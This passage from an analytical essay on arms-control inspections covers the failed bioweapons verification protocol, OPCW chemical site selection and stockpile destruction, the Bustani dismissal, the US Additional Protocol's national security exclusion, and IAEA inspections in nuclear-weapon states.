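The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also bans a whole class of weapons for every party, but it has no inspectors. Diplomats spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add them, and considered using the CWC as a model. The chairman's 2001 draft provided for routine "transparency visits" to declared sites and for investigations of suspected violations. It also included an intermediate step, "clarification visits", which would have let a state answer questions about a laboratory without first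 facing a formal accusation. Asada compares these visits to the wider access that IAEA inspectors have under the Additional Protocol.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft protocol and that redrafting would not fix it. He said it would do little to catch violators and would put American biodefence work and company secrets at risk. The first objection had substance, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and its operators can sterilise it much more easily than a chemical plant can remove traces of nerve agent. Supporters of the protocol, including America's European allies, replied that some visits would be better than none. The talks required consensus, so the American rejection ended them.

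Six months later in Geneva, John Bolton, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, praised the CWC's challenge inspections as "a flexible and indispensable tool" (quoted in Tucker). The United States had not used them, and section 307 was still in force. It had sought no exemption for itself from biological weapons inspections, and its refusal to accept them left every other party without them too.

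## 1997 to 2026: which states chemical weapons inspectors have visited

In 1998, when Congress gave the President a right to refuse chemical weapons inspections, OPCW inspectors were already working at American weapons depots. The United States and Russia owned most of the world's declared chemical weapons, and for about two decades inspectors spent more time in those two countries than anywhere else.

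Other members with large chemical industries receive short visits to a small share of their plants, and most of the rest receive no routine visits. Only 80 of the treaty's 193 members have an industrial site that inspectors may visit, according to the annual report for 2024 by the OPCW (2025). For the other 113, many of them developing countries, the burden is mostly paperwork.

### Destroying the stockpiles

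Eight states declared chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and a state that asked the OPCW not to name it, widely understood to be South Korea. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States nearly 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total.

Inspectors stayed at each destruction plant for as long as it was running. They counted the shells and rockets going in, watched the work on camera, checked samples of the agent and confirmed that nothing usable came out. The United States destroyed weapons at nine sites and Russia at seven, often at several at once.

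The OPCW measures its work in inspector-days, each of which is one inspector working for one day. A team of five stationed at a plant for a year uses 1,825 inspector-days, while all 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2024 took 2,223. Even a small resident team therefore subjected an American or Russian plant to much more inspection than any chemical company receives.

Under the treaty, a state with a stockpile must also pay to destroy it and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, for the inspectors who monitor the destruction. These terms are harsher than those of the IAEA's model agreement, under which the agency pays its own expenses. The American destruction programme cost roughly $40 billion. Russia had foreign help, including about $1 billion from the United States for a plant at Shchuchye in the Urals region.

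The treaty set a deadline of 2007 and allowed one extension, to April 2012. When it became clear that neither Russia nor the United States would finish by then, the members voted 101 to 1 in December 2011, with Iran opposed, to let the work continue with additional reports and visits. Russia finished in September 2017. The OPCW confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the United States, the last of the eight, had finished too, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

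This is probably the best case of great powers accepting the heavier burden under a treaty open to all states, but the burden was easier to accept than it looks. In 1985, years before the treaty existed, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile because the weapons were old and some were leaking. Inspectors who watched the destruction learned little about any weapon the United States meant to keep, and they left when the weapons were gone.

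### The Americans as hosts

Smithson found that American officials refused to let the resident inspectors do some weighing and restricted their tagging. The United States was also late in declaring its chemical industry, which caused a separate quarrel with Europe.

The OPCW had to pay for inspections first and bill for them afterwards, and states with stockpiles often paid late. Late payments contributed to a cash shortage in 2001 that forced the organisation to cut back its inspections. An inspected state can thus reduce the number of inspections by paying late, perhaps without intending to.

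The number of complaints about the United States is poor evidence that it behaved worse than other hosts. It had inspectors on site every day, so some friction was inevitable, whereas a country inspected once a decade has few chances to dispute details such as weighing scales. The refusals are better evidence, because they limited what inspectors could check.

### The removal of José Bustani

The most serious dispute was over José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who had led the OPCW since it opened in 1997. Its members had re-elected him without opposition in 2000, but in early 2002 the United States asked him to resign. He refused, and an American motion of no confidence failed to get the two-thirds it needed in the Executive Council. The United States then called a special meeting of all the members, who dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Russia and China both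 voted against.

American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging the budget, demoralising his staff and launching initiatives without consulting members. Bustani had been trying to persuade Saddam Hussein's government to join the treaty, which would have brought OPCW inspectors to Baghdad. He believed Washington wanted him out because successful inspections would weaken its case for war. His defenders added that he had annoyed the Americans by insisting on inspecting them as strictly as everyone else.

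The financial problems were real, but he did not cause all of them, since some members paid late. The Iraq explanation fits the timing, and American officials did object to his approaches to Baghdad. Iraqi membership may not have changed much, since the UN inspectors who returned that November did not prevent the invasion, but nobody in Washington could have known that in April. The two explanations could both be true, since officials may have thought him a bad manager and a nuisance over Iraq.

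Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In 2003 the tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful because member states had given only vague reasons and denied him a fair procedure, and it awarded him compensation. The ruling did not establish the American motive.

The United States had one vote, like every other member, but it paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's regular budget. Many governments feared for the organisation's survival if the United States stopped paying or left. A small state with a grievance against the chief inspector could not have created that fear. The United States therefore had unusual influence over who ran the inspections, while hosting some of the most intensive ones in the world.

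### Four kinds of chemical plant

Industry inspections cover three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and one large residual class. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no peaceful use outside research and medicine. Schedule 2 contains weapons ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 chemicals, including phosgene, have been used as weapons or to make them, but also have large commercial markets.

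The fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers sites that make organic chemicals that are not on any of the lists. A site must be declared if each year it makes more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, according to a guide from NACWC. Nerve agents contain phosphorus and often fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a plant that handles these elements may have the equipment to make weapons.

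| Class | Sites open to inspection | Countries with such sites | Inspections in 2024 | Average inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 24 | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 31 | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 80 | 137 | 8 |

The figures come from the OPCW's annual report. Inspectors typically visit a Schedule 1 site every two or three years. At the 2024 rate, they would need 32 years to visit every site in the fourth class once.

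The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic cut that to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and the number had recovered only to 200 by 2024. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance that year, though 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. They also inspected three sites that should not have been open to inspection, because the host countries had made mistakes in their declarations. Inspectors took and analysed samples on only six visits.

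### How the OPCW chooses

The fourth class has more than 4,000 sites and the OPCW makes fewer than 150 visits to them a year, so most of the argument about fairness concerns how it picks the sites. When these inspections began in 2000, the OPCW first drew a country and then drew a site within it, according to an OPCW presentation. Each country had the same chance of being drawn, whether it had four plants or a thousand.

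Switzerland and the United States jointly proposed changing this by weighting each country by its number of plants, according to a 2004 American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks. The change would move inspections away from countries with small industries. Because the United States has a large chemical industry, it would probably have received more inspections under its own proposal. In 2008 the OPCW adopted a formula that counts both the number of plants and their relevance to the treaty.

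The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the current version, which gives each site a relevance score. Handling phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine carries a weight of 7 instead of 1. Pesticides and medicines also carry a weight of 7, while fertilisers get 1. Sites making between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year get three times the weight of smaller or larger ones, presumably because very large plants tend to make a single product and are hard to convert. An inspection within the past ten years lowers the score.

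Each country then receives two sets of points:

geographical points = 1 + ½ × √(number of sites)

technical points = 1 + ½ × √(sum of the sites' relevance scores)

A country's chance of selection in each draw is the average of its share of all geographical points and its share of all technical points.

Suppose only two countries belong to the treaty. Largeland has 100 sites and Smallland has four. Every site has a relevance score of 9, and the OPCW has ten inspections to give out.

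Largeland gets 1 + ½ × √100 = 6 geographical points and Smallland gets 1 + ½ × √4 = 2, so their shares are 75 and 25 per cent. The relevance scores add up to 900 in Largeland and 36 in Smallland, which gives 16 and 4 technical points, or 80 and 20 per cent. The average of the two shares gives Largeland a 77.5 per cent chance in each draw and Smallland 22.5 per cent. Largeland can expect about eight of the ten inspections and Smallland about two.

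Largeland receives more inspections, but each of its plants is much less likely to be inspected. It can expect 7.75 inspections for every 100 sites, while Smallland can expect more than 50. This is because of the square roots, which give a country with 25 times as many sites only about three and a half times as many visits.

Taking square roots also weakens the effect of risk. If Smallland's four factories made pesticides and the OPCW scored each one 100 for relevance instead of 9, the country's expected visits would rise from 2.25 to about 3.3. A roughly elevenfold increase in the score would raise expected visits by less than 50%.

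The treaty also limits the inspections a country can receive in any year to three plus 5 per cent of the number of its declared Schedule 3 and fourth-class sites, up to a maximum of 20. Largeland's limit is eight and Smallland's is three. A country reaches the maximum at 340 sites, so one with 1,000 sites can have at most 2 per cent of them inspected in a year. Of all the selection rules, this limit helps the largest industrial powers most, although it does not name them.

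In the real draw, the OPCW also divides each country's uninspected sites into three pools by relevance and takes 85 per cent of first-time inspections from the top pool, 10 per cent from the middle and 5 per cent from the bottom. It sets aside a further share for repeat visits, which was 5 per cent until 2011 and had risen to 20 per cent by 2015, according to another OPCW presentation.

### Where the inspectors go

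The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) compares each region's share of the fourth-class sites with the share of inspections it would have received under a full plan of 162 inspections for 2022. Asian countries had 59 per cent of the sites and would have received 51 per cent of the inspections. The group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, had 31 per cent of the sites and would have received 32 per cent of the inspections. Eastern Europe and Latin America together had 9 per cent of the sites and would have received 16 per cent of the inspections. Africa's share of each was 1 per cent.

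The ceiling accounts for part of this difference. Before the OPCW applied it, the number of sites selected in a country closely followed the number available there, with a correlation of 0.98. When some countries reached their limits, the OPCW passed their surplus inspections to others, which lowered the correlation to 0.89.

China, India and other developing countries with growing chemical industries have long argued that too many visits go to the fourth class. They say the schedules already rank chemicals by danger, so inspectors should concentrate on the chemicals closest to weapons. Western governments reply that the number of sites and the capabilities of their equipment also matter. A flexible pesticide plant that has never handled a listed chemical may be easier to convert to nerve agent production than a huge Schedule 3 factory that makes phosgene for plastics.

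I̶t is the second argument that fits the chemistry better, but the selection method only partly follows it.

The most relevant sites made up 22 per cent of those available for inspection in 2022 and 40 per cent of the planned inspections. Within the top pool, low-scoring sites made up 14 per cent of all sites but 25 per cent of those chosen. The OPCW forms the pools country by country, so a small country's highest-ranked sites enter the top pool even if they would rank low worldwide. Some inspections therefore go to fairly harmless plants to spread visits across more countries.

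Countries with few plants complain instead that inspectors keep returning to the same sites. Inspectors had seen almost all the fourth-class sites in three-quarters of the countries that have them, but four or five countries still had a great many unvisited. China, with the world's largest chemical industry, is very likely one of these four or five. The OPCW changed its method in 2019 to make quick returns less likely, and planned repeat visits fell from 34 in 2020 to 16 in 2022. Cutting them further would shift more inspections to the few countries with many unvisited plants, which are also the most likely to reach the ceiling.

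### After the stockpiles

By 2024 industry inspections took up 63 per cent of the OPCW's inspector-days. Another 23 per cent went on non-routine missions, in a year when its teams worked in Syria and Ukraine. The other 14 per cent went on all other chemical weapons work, including the remaining American destruction work.

In 2024, inspectors still visited the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky every three months to check the disposal of leftover weapon parts. They made their last visit in October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Inspectors still occasionally visit a former weapons factory that Russia has converted to civilian use.

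China now hosts more weapons-related inspections than either, because of shells that Japanese forces left behind in the Second World War. Inspectors made 14 visits to these sites in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Japan has to provide the money, experts and equipment for the clean-up, while China has to cooperate. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far. China has to accept the inspectors, but it also has good reason to want them there.

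The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, which would restore the pre-pandemic level. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the increase. In March 2026 the organisation's head warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing even that year's plan. Countries already at the limit of 20 cannot receive more inspections in the two largest classes of plant, so any extra inspections in those classes would have to go to countries with smaller industries.

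## 1993 to 2009: the Additional Protocol and the American national security exclusion

Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, as chemical inspectors do now, and Iraq took advantage of this. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had been running an advanced secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it close to buildings that inspectors were visiting. Senator Joe Biden later told his colleagues that inspectors had no mandate to enter an undeclared enrichment plant even if it was across the hall from a declared one, and that in some cases "it was about that bad" (Congressional Record, *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2004).

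The IAEA's staff spent four years working out a remedy, and in 1997 the agency's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A non-weapon state that signs must accept all of it, while the five nuclear-weapon states may choose which parts to accept. The United States, the protocol's strongest supporter, accepted the whole text but added a right to set it aside wherever national security was at stake. The main record of that decision is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004).

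### What the Model Protocol adds

Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material. Under the Model Protocol, a state also reports on what it would need to make such material. It lists its uranium mines, centrifuge factories, trade in specialised equipment and nuclear plans for the next ten years, and describes every building on each nuclear site. It also reports research on the fuel cycle, the steps from ore to spent fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material. Most of this is due within 180 days. A government planning a secret bomb would need workshops and imported parts long before it had any plutonium, so these reports give the IAEA a chance to notice earlier.

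The protocol also provides for a new kind of visit called complementary access. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site and want to see another building there, two hours' notice is enough, or less in exceptional cases. Such visits would have covered the room across the hall in Iraq.

Inspectors have narrower rights away from nuclear sites. They may go to a centrifuge factory or a research laboratory only to settle a question about the state's declaration, and they must normally let the state explain first. They may ask to go anywhere else in the country to take environmental samples, such as soil, water or wipes from surfaces. A laboratory can find traces of enriched uranium or plutonium in these samples. A state that cannot let inspectors in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, such as at a neighbouring location. Sampling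 across a whole region needs separate approval from the Board, which had not given it by 2004.

At Germany's suggestion, the Additional Protocol also forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". American officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that without this rule, the IAEA would have spent most of its effort on Canada, Japan and the European Community, which had the most to declare. The OPCW's ceiling on visits also reduces the burden on countries with large industries, but the IAEA's rule is better justified because it frees inspectors to go where something looks wrong.

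### Why Washington signed

Many non-weapon states tried to weaken the draft, arguing that the new measures would be too intrusive and expensive and would put their companies at a disadvantage against American ones. The United States responded as it had in 1967, by promising to accept the same measures with an exception for national security. According to the administration, this offer was critical to winning over Germany and Japan, whose governments relied on it when they asked their parliaments to approve their own protocols. The United States signed its version on 12 June 1998.

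The Congressional Budget Office estimated that keeping the promise would cost the government $20 million to $30 million in preparations and then $10 million to $15 million a year, mostly to protect military and company secrets. It put the IAEA's extra costs for inspections in the United States at about $240,000 a year. On these figures, the American government's annual costs would be at least 40 times the IAEA's.

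### What the exclusion covers and who decides

Article 1.b of the American protocol, the national security exclusion, lets the United States decline to apply the protocol wherever it would give inspectors access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to places and information connected with them.

The United States uses this right mainly when it draws up its declaration, before inspectors ask for access. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons production, testified that the Energy Department would declare an activity only if it could safely let inspectors in. A written answer to the committee explained that declaring a place and then refusing entry would hurt American efforts to persuade other countries to accept the protocol.

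The national security exclusion sets the United States apart from non-weapon states more than any rule about visits does. Inspectors in Japan use the protocol to look for undeclared nuclear work because such work would be a violation, whereas the United States normally exercises its right to the exclusion by leaving work out of its declaration.

Mark Esper, then a Defense Department official, said that as a general rule the United States would declare none of the department's current or former sites. In a letter of 30 April 2002, Ambassador Kenneth Brill told the IAEA that the United States might also use the exclusion for some activities at civil nuclear locations. He said it would refuse environmental sampling at every current or former weapons production site and would make "full and repeated use" of its special rights.

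The department that holds the secrets decides whether to invoke the exclusion, even at a site that another agency runs. This probably favours the most cautious agency. The department does not have to explain its decision to the IAEA. Brill called these decisions "a unilateral prerogative of the United States", and Brooks testified that the IAEA had no right to challenge or even question them. By contrast, if a non-weapon state refuses access, the IAEA's Board can weigh that refusal when it decides whether to go to the UN Security Council.

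Outsiders have no published definition to judge the exclusion by. The committee asked the administration what "direct national security significance" meant and whether it covered only the weapons complex or also civil power and research. The published report prints the question, followed by the word "deleted". Senators did receive classified briefings on the principles.

Managed access is a milder alternative. Any state with the protocol may use managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build a weapon. Article 1.c also lets the United States use it for national security. The measures resemble those in chemical inspections, and in exceptional cases the government may let only individual inspectors into part of a site. Officials expected to use managed access where civil and secret work share an installation.

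The United States could combine these rights at a laboratory where one team studies reactor fuel and another, two doors away, works on warheads. The Energy Department could declare the fuel research and cover up anything sensitive when inspectors came. If that seemed too risky, it could leave the fuel research undeclared, along with the warhead work. Even after declaring the research, it could take the laboratory off the list or stop a visit that had begun. If inspectors asked to take a sample in the warhead team's room, the government could refuse without giving a reason.

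The IAEA never replied to Brill's letter, and committee staff who asked officials in Washington and Vienna found no sign that the agency objected. Its Board had approved the American protocol, including the exclusion, in 1998. An American President who uses the exclusion therefore breaks no agreement, whereas one who refused a chemical weapons inspection would violate the CWC.

### The Senate's terms

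At the committee's hearing on 29 January 2004, officials repeatedly stressed how little the IAEA could do in the United States. They had reason to emphasise the limits, since they were talking to senators who worried about secrets. Esper said the government could deny access "anytime, anyplace", though Brooks was more careful about the exclusion's scope and said it was "not a national inconvenience exemption". Susan Burk of the State Department argued that inspections would still serve a "political purpose" by showing American support for non-proliferation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*.

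The Senate approved the protocol unanimously on 31 March, as the Arms Control Association's *Senate Passes Additional Protocol* records. It attached two conditions and eight understandings, none of which the government had to send to the IAEA.

The conditions required the President to certify before ratification that the government would finish its preparations within 180 days of ratifying. The first condition covered rules for using the exclusion and managed access, along with counterintelligence training at sensitive sites. The second covered assessments of what information each site might reveal.

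The first understanding made Brill's letter the standard for carrying out the protocol. Another required the government to notify Congress of places it added to the declaration or removed for security reasons, and gave Congress 60 days to block an addition. The Senate also stated that the protocol did not oblige the United States to hand over classified nuclear weapons data, and that the President must report any damaging leak of company secrets by IAEA staff. It treated the agreed list of managed access measures as examples, so the government could use others. Two understandings required yearly reports, one on efforts to get non-weapon states to adopt protocols and the other on American help to the IAEA.

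The last understanding concerned changes to the protocol. The IAEA's Board can amend the lists of activities and equipment that states must report, by majority vote if necessary, and changes take effect four months later. The Senate declared that amendments would take effect for the United States only in line with its constitutional requirements, "as the United States determines" them. The committee, thinking of states with illegal programmes, had warned in its report that the protocol could suffer seriously if a state could exempt itself from new reporting duties.

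### The law of 2006

Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006. In the law's opening findings, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, Congress found that carrying out the protocol might encourage other countries to adopt their own, and that the United States had accepted it partly to open its civil nuclear activities to the same inspections as theirs.

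The rules on environmental sampling are much stricter. Before inspectors may take a sample, the President must find that the sample is necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared nuclear work in a non-weapon state. He must also find that sampling will not expose anything of direct national security significance, and report both findings to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* adds that neither "setting a good example" nor building political support for sampling elsewhere makes a sample necessary.

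Congress accepted the protocol largely as an example to others, then barred the government from using that as a reason to allow sampling. A sample from Tennessee would rarely help inspectors find a secret plant on another continent, unless they were testing a new method, so the rule comes close to a ban.

The law also excludes every current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance from declarations and inspections. It requires a security review, at least every five years, of the sites open to inspection. Nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism may not serve as inspectors there, and government staff must accompany inspectors throughout an inspection.

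Any state may object to an inspector or send escorts, so these last two rules are not very unusual. The administration told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States had turned down about ten inspectors in the previous decade. The sampling rule is a more serious restriction because it limits what inspectors can find out once they arrive.

The protocol took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after the United States had signed it.

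### Five protocols compared

NTI (2021), an American non-proliferation organisation, says the protocols of all five nuclear-weapon states vary "significantly" from the model. The American text departs from the model in one article, while China and Russia removed most of the model's substance from theirs. The table is based on the administration's 2004 answers to the Senate.

| State | What it declares | Complementary access | National security exclusion |
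|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Everything in the model, apart from exclusions | As in the model, apart from exclusions | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Mostly activities linked to non-weapon states | Yes, to help detect secret work in non-weapon states | No |
| France | Mostly activities linked to non-weapon states | Yes, mainly to help detect secret work in non-weapon states | No |
| Russia | Mainly nuclear trade and cooperation with non-weapon states | None | Yes |
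| China | Mainly nuclear trade and cooperation with non-weapon states | None | No |

Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) reports that the same pattern held two decades later, and that the United States was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to host a complementary access visit.

Britain and France protected their weapons work by keeping their protocols narrow. Most of their civil nuclear companies still had something to declare, because they dealt with European states that had no nuclear weapons. Their European neighbours accepted the narrower terms partly because Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, already inspected British and French civil plants.

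The American protocol has the broadest coverage and the strongest exemption. The British protocol was stricter in one respect, because the IAEA could ask to sample an undeclared place in Britain without first consulting the government. American officials said they would not choose to give up such consultations.

A protocol without access still has some use. If China reports selling centrifuge parts to a country that has not reported buying them, the IAEA has a reason to question that country. In a statement to the Senate committee, an expert judged that information about exports and nuclear cooperation would be the most useful part of the American declaration too. China's short protocol therefore provides a fair share of what the IAEA most wants from a nuclear-weapon state, but it gives inspectors no right to visit a Chinese factory to check that the report is true.

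### Whether the gesture was worth making

The case for the exclusion rests on the protocol's purpose, which is to help the IAEA conclude that a non-weapon state has no undeclared nuclear work. The United States openly does nuclear work that it does not declare to the IAEA, so no amount of access could support that conclusion there. On this reasoning, the IAEA loses nothing when the United States keeps it out of a warhead plant.

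That is convincing for warhead plants but less so for civil work, where Washington had promised to accept the same measures as its commercial rivals. Washington can exclude civil activities with no public definition of what qualifies and no duty to explain its choices, so it cannot prove that it is keeping that promise. No public evidence suggests that it has used the exclusion to spare a company trouble, but outsiders would probably not find out if it had.

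Supporters also say that the American example persuaded other countries. When the committee reported in March 2004, 39 states had protocols in force, Japan among them, and the United States had not yet ratified its own. By June 2026, 140 states had both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, according to the Japanese diplomat 清水 (2026) in *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*. But other factors also encouraged countries to adopt the protocol. Iran's and Libya's secret programmes came to light in these years, and the IAEA ran seminars to promote the protocol. In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that only states that had signed one should be able to import civil nuclear equipment.

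The strongest evidence concerns the negotiations of the 1990s, when the American offer answered a specific objection that some governments had raised. But even this evidence comes mostly from officials who were seeking Senate approval. As with the voluntary offers, the promise seems to have had more effect than any inspections that followed.

Critics consider the gesture empty. Biden, who voted for the protocol, called the earlier American voluntary offer "more symbolic than real". According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, was still demanding in 2023 that the nuclear-weapon states accept full safeguards.

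Some states have also kept declining the protocol. The IAEA reported in mid-2025 that 47 had yet to bring one into force. An American official raised the protocol in Argentina in May 2003, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) still lists none for the country. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

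The American exclusion is probably not to blame for all this. Iran, for instance, stopped applying its protocol in February 2021 after almost three years of American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But the holdouts show that an example can achieve little with a government that does not want more inspection. Some nuclear-weapon states press such governments harder than others do. Russia, whose own protocol allows no access, insists that signing one "must remain entirely voluntary", in the words of its Permanent Mission to the United Nations.

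The expert statement to the Senate committee raised a different worry, that if American officials stretched the rules on managed access for commercial secrets at an ordinary civil plant, other governments could do the same. Non-weapon states cannot claim a national security exclusion, but their protocols contain the same managed access rules. The statement therefore advised officials to keep asking whether they would want a country like Iran to have the same right.

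## 1981 to 2026: the record of nuclear inspections in weapon and non-weapon states

The voluntary offers and additional protocols set out what the IAEA may inspect in nuclear-weapon states, but the agency has inspected only a small part of it. The public figures are incomplete, and the fullest comparison with non-weapon states dates from 1986.

### Nine sites in 1986

That year the IAEA spent about 900 inspector-days in the four nuclear-weapon states with agreements in force and about 7,400 in non-weapon states, according to von Baeckmann. The nuclear-weapon states therefore received about 11 per cent of the total.

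The early suggestion of a fifth to a third of full effort referred to the work needed to inspect all these states' own civil plants, not the IAEA's work worldwide. Von Baeckmann gives no figure for that work, but a rough estimate is possible. If the United States and Britain still had as many eligible facilities as all the non-weapon states combined, as in 1970, full inspection there would have taken about another 7,400 days. A fifth to a third of that is about 1,480 to 2,470 days, while the actual 900 days come to 12 per cent. This estimate of the shortfall is crude, because other countries had built many reactors since 1970.

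Inspectors spent the 900 days at only nine sites. In the United States, they visited a fuel factory and two power reactors, and in Britain an enrichment plant, a spent fuel pond and a plutonium store. They also visited a spent fuel pond at a French reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, and one power reactor and one research reactor in the Soviet Union. The average was 100 days per site, so inspections burdened these sites' operators but not most of their domestic competitors. For this reason, the IAEA tried to rotate its choices among similar plants.

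### The American record

In the mid-2010s, the United States had about 300 facilities on the list it offered to the IAEA for inspection. The agency had carried out more than 700 inspections since 1981, but at only about 20 of those facilities, according to *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That averages about 20 inspections a year, and about 35 per inspected facility.

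At the time of the paper, the IAEA had selected five facilities. Four only had to keep accounts and send reports. The fifth, a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, also received inspections.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants, gives smaller numbers. Its web page *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, last updated in December 2020, counts more than 250 facilities placed on the list over the years and 12 inspected since 1980. These numbers cover only sites the NRC licenses. Most of the difference comes from the Energy Department's laboratories and storage sites, including Savannah River. The gap between 20 and 12 inspected sites suggests that about eight belonged to the department, although the two counts end at different dates.

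Neither source says how many complementary access visits the United States has hosted under its Additional Protocol.

### Ten facilities in 2024

The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) takes its list of facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states from the IAEA's annual report for 2024. The list includes facilities under safeguards and any others that contained safeguarded material. The French and British inspection counts come from those countries' own authorities.

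| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 | Inspections, where published |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | Not published |
| France | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | 10 visits, 61 inspector-days |
| Russia | 1 storage facility | Not published |
| United Kingdom | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities | 37 inspections |
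| United States | 1 storage facility | Not published |

The total is ten sites, one more than were inspected in 1986, even though China has joined since then. The kinds of facility have changed more than the number. Four of the nine sites in 1986 were reactors, but the 2024 list had only one, and most of the others either stored nuclear material or could produce material close to weapons grade. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) lists the same kinds of facility in the same countries for 2022.

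India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT. In 2024, India had 16 facilities under safeguards, more than the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states combined, and Pakistan had ten. Both countries exclude their military plants from inspection, as the five do, but the IAEA safeguards every facility that their agreements cover.

Oversight of sites that the IAEA does not inspect also differs by country. Euratom can inspect every French site with civil nuclear material, even if the IAEA never does. British sites lost Euratom inspection when the United Kingdom left the European Union. The US regulator oversees American commercial plants, but no foreign inspectors visit a plant unless the IAEA selects it.

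### What the missing counts conceal

The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in nuclear-weapon states, so nobody outside the agency can update the 11 per cent share from 1986. Outsiders also cannot tell whether inspectors go to the Chinese reactor every month or once a year, or whether a Chinese enrichment plant gets the same scrutiny as a Japanese one. The American promise of equal procedures inside selected plants is just as hard to check.

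The French and British figures are of limited use. If all of Britain's 37 inspections took place at its three listed facilities, each was inspected about once a month. France reports 61 inspector-days at three plants, or about 20 per plant, a fifth of the 1986 average. The lower figure might mean lighter inspection, but cameras and automatic instruments now do some of the inspectors' work, and the plants are different. Britain does not report inspector-days, so the two countries' totals cannot be added together.

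The agency's annual findings are also narrower for nuclear-weapon states. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 non-weapon states remained in peaceful activities, which is its strongest finding. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it could conclude only that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. In its 2022 findings, the agency said that nobody had withdrawn material from the selected facilities in France, Russia or the United Kingdom, but it gave no such assurance for China or the United States. Material can be withdrawn for non-military reasons, but the agency did not explain in its published findings what happened.

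### Where the inspectors go instead

The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 sites worldwide in 2024. The ten facilities in nuclear-weapon states make up less than 1 per cent of these sites, although some of the sites are small, such as university laboratories with a few grams of material.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how the agency now divides its effort among non-weapon states. Analysts list every route a state could take to obtain enough material for a bomb, by diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. They estimate how long each route would take and sort them into three groups: up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. The agency checks short routes and those involving plutonium or highly enriched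 uranium most often and most intensively.

A country with a store of separated plutonium could divert enough for a bomb in weeks, so inspectors come often. A country with only a small research reactor would first have to produce plutonium and build a secret plant to extract it, which gives inspectors more time to notice.

By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol and had received its strongest finding. In almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. The agency says the method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination", meaning that the same rules can lead to different results for different states. But it has not yet decided how to apply the method to nuclear-weapon states. The method's central question is how a state could get its first bomb, which makes little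 sense for states that already have bombs.

Japan has long been among the most heavily inspected states because its enrichment and reprocessing facilities and tonnes of separated plutonium give it several short possible routes to a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's public summary for 2024 does not include the number of days its staff spent there.

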